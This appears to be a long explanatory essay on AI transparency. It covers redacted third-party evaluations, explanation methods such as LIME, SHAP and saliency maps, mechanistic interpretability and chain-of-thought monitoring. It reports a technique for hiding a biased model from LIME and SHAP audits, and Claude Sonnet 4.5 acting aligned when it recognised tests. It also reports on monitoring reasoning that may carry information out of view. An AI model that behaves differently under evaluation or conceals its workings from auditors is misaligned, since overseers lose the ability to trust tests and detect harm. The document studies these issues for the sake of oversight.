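METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, gave the public conclusions without most of the evidence. METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on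 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR was free to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they usually can't learn from a company's own report, but they cannot evaluate the missing evidence themselves.

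From the public figures alone, an outsider could believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9, but Brinsa notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The redactions also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, and readers would need that to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

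Even so, the evaluators found something the public could not have. In August Anthropic had said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read a private version in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

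Evaluators do not always face such heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. Companies may be more willing to share evidence about that risk than about how to do research faster.

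If Anthropic had redacted nothing in the November assessment, outsiders would have learned far more about its research but probably little about how its models work, because METR was studying the pace of development. Outsiders could also have offered their own interpretations of the evidence, which would have been useful because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what much of it meant.

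## Explanations of individual outputs

Little of what companies disclose would help a refused loan applicant dispute the bank's decision or reapply with a better chance. Every explanation of an output has an audience and a purpose, and one that suits an engineer may be useless to an applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes three purposes for explanations given to the person a decision affects: to help them understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) mentions other audiences, such as data scientists debugging a model and regulators checking its effect on customers.

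An explanation is persuasive if the person receiving it accepts it, useful if it serves their purpose, and faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. Suppose a bank's neural network lowered an applicant's score because of her postcode, but a clerk tells her that her income was too low. She may believe this, since banks do consider income. But the explanation is unfaithful, and it will also prove useless if she finds a better-paid job and applies again. A printout of every weight and activation behind her score would be completely faithful but useless to her.

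Researchers also use "faithful" in a weaker sense, for an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs. Rudin shows that such an explanation can misrepresent how the model works. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, someone could build a second model that predicts the first one's outputs fairly accurately from race. The second model would then "explain" that the first predicts a man's rearrest because he is black, even though the first doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of the court tool COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

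### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the best-known method for building a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one around a single input. To explain how a model classified an email, for example, LIME works as follows:

1. It describes the email in terms a person can read, such as a list of the words it contains, even if the model uses something less readable.
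2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original email and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

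In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π stands for the weights in step 4, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Such explanations can be very useful for finding faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re" to classify one post, though these have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who saw this would know that the classifier was likely to fail on posts from elsewhere.

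A local surrogate can be badly wrong about inputs other than the one it explains. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but becomes unreliable at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where those limits are, but people given a surrogate as an explanation usually don't know where it becomes unreliable.

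Linear surrogates are also poorly suited to inputs that matter only in combination. Mittelstadt and colleagues use an example from Tim Miller in which someone believes a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether that belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or partly on each, and a linear model cannot express that the two matter together.

### Shapley attribution

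Shapley values are a principled way to divide the credit. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players who had earned it jointly. In machine learning the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. The attribution to input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have a baseline value that stands for "absent". The formula is equivalent to switching the inputs on one at a time, noting how much the output changes when i comes on, and averaging over every possible order.

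Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. First, the attributions sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Second, an absent input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its attribution does not fall. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires an output for every combination of inputs, and 50 inputs have more than a quadrillion combinations, so the paper's method, SHAP, approximates them.

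Two small models show how much the method leaves out. Each has two inputs, A and B, which can be 0 or 1.

| A | B | First model: 1 only if A and B are both 1 | Second model: 0.5A + 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a baseline of zero, each input's attribution for the output at A = B = 1 is the average of what it adds when switched on first and when switched on second. In the first model, A adds 0 if switched on first and 1 if switched on second, so its attribution is 0.5. In the second model, A adds 0.5 in either order, so its attribution is also 0.5. The same holds for B. Both models therefore give the same output with the same explanation, although they compute different functions.

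The difference could matter a lot to an applicant. Suppose A means a steady job and B means no missed payments. A woman with both gets a score of 1 and the same explanation from either model. If she then misses a payment, her score falls to 0 under the first model but only to 0.5 under the second.

A different baseline can distinguish these two models. If absent inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, each attribution is 0.375 in the first model and 0.25 in the second. But other pairs of models would then be indistinguishable, because the method always reduces many outputs to a few numbers. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, it reduces the outputs for more than a million input combinations to 20 attributions and a baseline.

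A linear surrogate fitted to all four rows with equal weights also has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 for both models, but it matches the second model exactly and misses every output of the first by 0.25. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can estimate this error and show it to the user. A bank that passed on only the coefficients would omit the only sign that the explanation was poor.

### Counterfactual explanations

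A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a change, they keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the input x′ until it minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving far from the real application. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. They suggest measuring distance by adding up the changes to all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This puts pounds and years on a comparable scale, and it favours changing a few inputs over changing many slightly.

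They tried the method on a small network of 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. With a cruder measure of distance, the search produced impossible students, whose race was 0.3 on a scale where white is 0 and black is 1. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

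Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depended on. The same counterfactual can also be true of many computations. For example, "If A had been 0, the output would have been 0" is true of both the first model in the table and a model that ignores B and copies A. But anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual.

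### Explanations that barely depend on the model

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back, and compared the maps before and after. They randomised Inception v3, a widely used network trained on photographs, in 17 stages, and ran the same test on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing.

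Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a saliency map that explains the network should change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, however much of the network the researchers randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but once the top layers were random, the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the classification and which counted against it.

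In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The researchers noted that an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures. A map like this can be persuasive because it highlights the object a person would look at, whether or not the network used it.

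These results are less general than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's outcome depends on the task. In modified tests, where each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomized. Passing the test rules out one serious fault, but it doesn't establish that a map is right, since nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

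### Hiding bias from LIME and SHAP

Adebayo and colleagues studied accidental failures, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest company could make an explanation method fail on purpose. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered copies of real cases, and those copies often don't resemble any real person. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish the copies from real cases. They built a model that decided real cases purely by race or gender but applied a harmless rule to any case the detector flagged as a copy.

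They tried this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants. When the harmless rule used one feature, LIME ranked that feature first, in place of race, for every test case in the first two datasets. In the German data, it did so in place of gender in 91% of cases. The trick moved the sensitive feature out of first place in SHAP's rankings in 84% to 100% of cases. When the rule used two features, the trick worked on SHAP in only 67% to 71% of cases.

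The attack has limits. The models built to fool SHAP agreed with the openly biased model on only 75% to 91% of real cases, so hiding the bias sometimes meant reducing it. Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a company would need to guess which tool a regulator would use. Researchers have also worked on defences against the attack, including the method proposed in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator with access to the real decisions could also detect the discrimination by comparing outcomes by race, even if the explanations showed no bias, because the models still discriminated against real people.

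### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still not help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The rest had a model with either two inputs or eight, and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference between the groups with a model had to come from the presentation.

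People who could see inside the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On average, they would have done better by copying the model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the coefficients, and therefore the cause of the error, were less likely to correct it than people who could not.

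A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave similar results. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the mistake more often than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that some apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual apartments. If so, a warning about unusual cases might help people more than more explanation of the model.

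Their participants were members of the public. A more recent experiment, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), included fraud analysts among its 37 participants, who completed 3,735 reviews judging whether cases were risky. Each case came with a model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley attribution, which differ in how they represent an absent input. No version reliably made the decisions more accurate. With three of them, the odds that reviewers reported greater confidence were about 50% to 60% higher.

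Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations could make people rely too much on a model. That is plausible, but greater confidence does not in itself make decisions worse, and the accuracy estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from some versions. Their other result is a clearer warning for anyone choosing an explanation method. The version that did best on a standard automated test of faithfulness, which removes the top-ranked inputs and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, also confused reviewers the most.

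Explanations have been more helpful when people used them to judge a model rather than a single case. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. They also improved a poor classifier by removing words it should not have relied on. For these tasks, it is enough to see that a classifier relies on the word "Posting", whereas a fraud analyst has to decide whether a particular transaction is fraudulent.

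### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Wachter and colleagues argue that a person can contest a decision without anyone examining the model's internal workings. If the bank's records wrongly put the woman's income at £30,000, she can learn from a counterfactual about income which figure to challenge, and a description of the network's weights would add nothing. The bank can also give her this explanation without revealing trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues were writing during a dispute over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that people who ask why something happened usually want a contrast, such as why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it, and a chance to reply. They want researchers to develop interactive methods that make decisions easier to contest.

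Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a model completely would be the model, she says, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and if one in ten is wrong, people can't trust the rest. An explanation also gives engineers a second model to troubleshoot. Complicated models make data-entry errors more likely: if staff mistype 1% of the 130 or more entries that COMPAS needs, more than half of defendants will have an error in their file. Rudin reports that the four-line model learned from Broward County's records predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, and a defendant could check it in a minute.

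Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates, which approximate a model over a range of inputs. A counterfactual explanation concerns a single altered input and can be exactly true, but it can omit other changes that would also have altered the outcome. A bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that another £15,000 of income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have done so too.

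Whether this matters depends on her complaint. Wachter and colleagues are right that she needs only the counterfactual to correct a wrong figure. To show that the bank discriminates, she needs much more, as they largely concede. They think large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find systematic bias than any explanation of individual decisions. A readable model would also help her, because she or her lawyer could check whether its rules use postcode. The apartment experiments suggest that people may overlook a fault even in a model they can read, but they would at least be examining the model itself.

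Rudin's remedy also requires a readable model that works well enough. Rudin says such models are common for tables of meaningful data, and the 2018 credit-scoring competition produced some. The bank would therefore need a good reason to prefer a neural network. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot has no readable model to switch to. Its users can ask the chatbot to explain an answer, but the explanation is another output of the same model.

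## Understanding the computation a model has learned

Researchers have to study a chatbot's computation itself to find out whether its explanation of an answer matches how it produced that answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. Researchers call this reverse engineering because engineers could take apart an unfamiliar engine in the same way.

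A claim to mechanistic understanding therefore needs a hypothesis about some of the model's internal parts, an intervention on those parts, and a prediction of how the model's behaviour will change. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of units in the bank's network uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity and lowers the scores of applicants under thirty. She could keep an application the same but replace those units' activations with the values they take for a different postcode. If she is right, only the scores of applicants under thirty should change.

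### Neurons and features

The most obvious parts to study are the network's units, or neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

For example, two activations can represent three concepts if concept A sets them to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying each activation by a concept's corresponding number and adding the results measures how strongly that concept is present. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and replacing negative results with zero leaves the right answer. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each measure only 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel out. So the arrangement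 works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse dictionary, a second network that they train to re-express the model's activations as a much longer list of features, very few of which are active at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. In simplified form, the training minimised

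‖y − ŷ‖² + λS(a)

where y is the output of the model's layers, ŷ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, a is the list of feature activations, S is a penalty on having many active features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on average for each token (a word or part of a word). Its reconstruction error was still about 22%. The researchers labelled features mainly by reading passages of text in which they were active, so the labels are human judgements about what the passages have in common.

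### Tracing and testing a circuit

A circuit is a group of features that interact to produce some behaviour. To trace one, Ameisen and colleagues replace layers of the model with the dictionary that imitates them. The resulting "replacement model" is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

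They therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt by adding back the errors. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point. The copy's outputs then match the model's exactly, and the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The researchers draw these influences as a graph and remove the least important parts, which typically eliminates nine-tenths of the nodes, including features, and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. They group similar features by hand.

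The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because a copy can reach the same output by another route. The researchers test it by altering activations in the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento. If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have had this effect, though the graph suggested that it also used such a shortcut.

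Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust these choices to fit the results. They also warn that the way they intervene guarantees some of the effects on other features. They consider changes in the model's final output the most important evidence.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same researchers studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Given 36 + 59, the model uses several paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 that lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so these two results determine the answer.

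The model needs intermediate features because a feature's activation depends on the total of separate contributions from the two numbers. A single feature couldn't detect directly from the two numbers that their sum is 5. If it responded to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of sums.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the estimate of size survived but the last digit changed, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself does not explain both answers, since it would give 98 in the first case but 92 in the second. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact numbers. Their graph correctly predicted which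 path each intervention would disrupt, but it did not reliably predict the answer.

A more precise test used a different context. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as they expected. They do not know how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

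When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. The reply was persuasive and gave a correct method, but it was unfaithful because it did not describe how the model had computed the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally.

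### Alignment researchers' use of "transparency"

Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, have often called this kind of work transparency. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists four ways that Olah, a leading researcher in the field, thinks "transparency and interpretability" could help. The most important, in his view, is to check what a model has learned before deploying it, so that developers can discard a bad model and try again.

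*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) describes three routes to a transparent model. Researchers can inspect a finished model, reward transparency during training, or design a model that is easier to understand from the start. The paper also distinguishes best-case transparency, which means understanding some part of a model well, such as the features for adding 6 and 9, from worst-case transparency, which means being able to say whether a property exists anywhere in the model. The tree has eight levels, from understanding individual parts to having tools that remain reliable when developers train a deceptive model against them.

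A laboratory could reach the top of this tree without telling outsiders anything, so a legislator would be mistaken to read Hubinger's call for transparency as a call for companies to publish more. Other alignment writing uses the word more broadly. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats interpretability as one approach to transparency, alongside building more transparent agents out of components that are still black boxes and replacing current machine learning methods altogether. Anthropic used the older sense in 2025, when it wrote that "transparency into the model's mechanisms" would let the company check whether a model was aligned with human values.

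### Disagreement over "mechanistic"

Replacing "transparency" with "mechanistic interpretability" does not remove the ambiguity. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the term:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a model's internals
- any research by a particular community, many of whose members came from AI safety
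- all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models

Olah, who was then working on image models, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, whose reliability was increasingly in doubt. The term first appeared publicly in 2020. When the researchers who used it moved on to language models, they met others who had been studying the internals of those models since at least 2016, with similar aims and often similar methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the label now often indicates who wrote a paper rather than what its authors did.

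Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly calls for falsifiable explanations of the end-to-end process. The addition study would probably not qualify, because it held the attention patterns fixed and did not explain them. It does meet the less demanding standard, which requires only a tested hypothesis about some of the model's parts. A company that says only that it has done mechanistic interpretability may have only observed which activations tend to accompany which inputs.

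### What the methods miss

Researchers can understand very small networks much more fully than larger ones. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model learned to add and subtract accurately, and it used the copied circuits for both.

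Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight into a commercial model on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases that worked, but even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. The copy of the model also becomes less reliable as the effects of an intervention spread. Its response is reasonably similar to the original's one layer later, but the differences grow considerably over further layers.

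Sharkey and colleagues identify problems at each step of reverse engineering. Networks do not divide naturally into neurons or layers, and sparse dictionaries lack solid theoretical foundations. A description of a part must explain both what activates it and what it affects. Researchers also need better ways to validate their descriptions, such as shared benchmarks and models built with known mechanisms. Many researchers look for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

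### Detecting hazards without correcting errors

A March 2026 study of medical triage, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues), showed how much this limitation can matter. It tested two language models on 400 patient cases, of which doctors had classified 144 as hazards and 256 as harmless. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme.

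One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. Yet a probe trained on its activations would score a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case about 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues then tried to use the models' internals to correct the missed hazards without losing those the models had caught.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
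|---|---|---|
| Suppress concepts linked to hazards (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplify dictionary features linked to hazards (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patch activations at one layer, highest strength tested (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add a steering vector, highest strength tested (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

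Steerling-8B is a model with built-in concepts that people can read and adjust. Its results in the table cover only the cases written by a doctor. Adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. The steering vector did best. It was the difference between Qwen's average activations on hazards it caught and on those it missed. Adding a large multiple of this vector while Qwen wrote its answer still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

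Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior, but this overstates the difference. They subtracted the percentage of hazards caught from a score for ranking cases, which is a different measure. They also classified Qwen's answers by searching for keywords, and a refined search raised the share of hazards caught from 45% to 73%. Their dictionary was weak too, since they trained it on only these 400 cases and about 9% of its features were active for each token, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Its failure is therefore little evidence of what a better dictionary could do.

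The study is still a good reason not to equate a successful probe with understanding. The probe learned what to look for from the doctors' labels, and nobody showed that Qwen used the same information to write its answers. Basu and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the probe, as a separate monitor that flags risky cases for a person to review. A hospital could benefit from such a monitor without knowing why the model misses those cases.

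### Conflicting explanations of one network

Interventions do not always settle what a network computes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

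In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, copies a single activation from the normal run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. Lan and colleagues warn that the result can depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt, and that measuring behaviour differently can change which parts of the model seem most important. They also cite work suggesting that several different circuits may match the same behaviour equally well.

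In June 2026, they called for a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually develop guidelines for auditors. The first guidelines they suggest are basic, such as testing a method on random networks (as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps) and reporting cases where it fails. A hospital would need at least these tests and failure reports before relying on a claim about a model's internals.

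### Whether full reverse engineering is the right goal

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. Nanda (2025) presented the change that December in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says its members were disappointed by progress toward that goal, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse dictionaries, which they judged mainly by how accurately activations could be reconstructed from few features. They later found that dictionaries were good for discovering unexpected things in a model, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers knew what they were looking for.

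The post gives several reasons to think a full account is still far off. Dictionaries have errors that do not appear to be going away, and models can compensate for an intervention, which makes its results hard to interpret. Today's models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, whereas most methods explain a single short output. Lillicrap and Kording's point about Go also suggests that a network may have no description short enough for a person to follow.

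Some critics think the goal was a mistake from the beginning. One researcher called the outcome entirely foreseeable in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The researcher had deliberately left interpretability out of an earlier research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Another commenter had the opposite complaint, that the team was giving up on deep understanding too soon. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have achieved less if they had worked only on projects likely to produce useful results within ten years.

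The DeepMind team replies to pessimists that partial understanding is already useful. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests where earlier models had misbehaved, but it had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared a pair of prompts to find a pattern in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They understood the model only very incompletely, but they learned that the original result was misleading.

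This is good evidence that access to a model's internals is useful, but weaker evidence for the value of understanding them. The post partly acknowledges this by calling the main result an application. It also notes that it is hard to show that such a change in behaviour comes from removing awareness of the test and not from a side effect. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to better decisions outside the field. They want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and further training, which often control language models better.

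Hubinger's distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency explains much of the disagreement. Partial understanding of a model can be enough to find a fault, fix it or cast doubt on a test, so the DeepMind team is probably right that researchers can do useful work without a full account. But partial understanding cannot show that a model has no dangerous mechanism, because the mechanism might be in a part that nobody has understood. A developer that wants to rule out deception by examining a model's internals would need a much fuller understanding than current methods provide.

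### Understanding that stays inside a laboratory

Most of these methods require a model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that outsiders therefore can't use them on many of the most capable models, whose safety is a major reason for the research. Anthropic's staff could study Haiku because they had its weights, and the public knows how it adds because the company chose to publish the results. Researchers from several organisations have since replicated and extended the tracing method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. But nobody without Haiku's weights can repeat the experiment in which suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 led the model to answer 98.

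The supplier of the bank's network could likewise confirm by experiment that some units track ethnicity, and keep the result to itself. It would then have a mechanistic understanding of that part of the network, but the bank, the regulator and the refused applicant would learn nothing.

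## Whether a model's written reasoning makes it transparent

The most capable chatbots write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer. Anyone shown this text can read it without the model's weights or special tools. A company that displays it could plausibly claim transparency in all three senses, because the company has released a record, the record gives reasons for an answer, and the reasons look like the model's own calculation.

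Companies can also withhold a model's written reasoning. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) note in *CoT-Proxy* that developers who build software on the strongest closed models cannot see the models' reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna returns summaries of its reasoning, which may leave out something important.

### How the text takes part in the computation

A language model writes one token at a time. Its layers process the text so far in order, each passing results only to later layers, and produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. A result from a late layer can therefore reach an early layer only by affecting what the model writes, which the early layer then processes on the next run.

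*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes a model's written reasoning as working memory. A model needs this memory when a task has more sequential steps than it can do without writing. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before and occupies a whole layer. The model can do at most 100 steps in sequence without writing, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times to finish.

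A model's written reasoning contains only a small part of what the model computes. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000), while the model's layers may compute many thousands of activations to choose it. The model can also use its activations for earlier tokens directly, so some information passes to later steps without appearing in the text.

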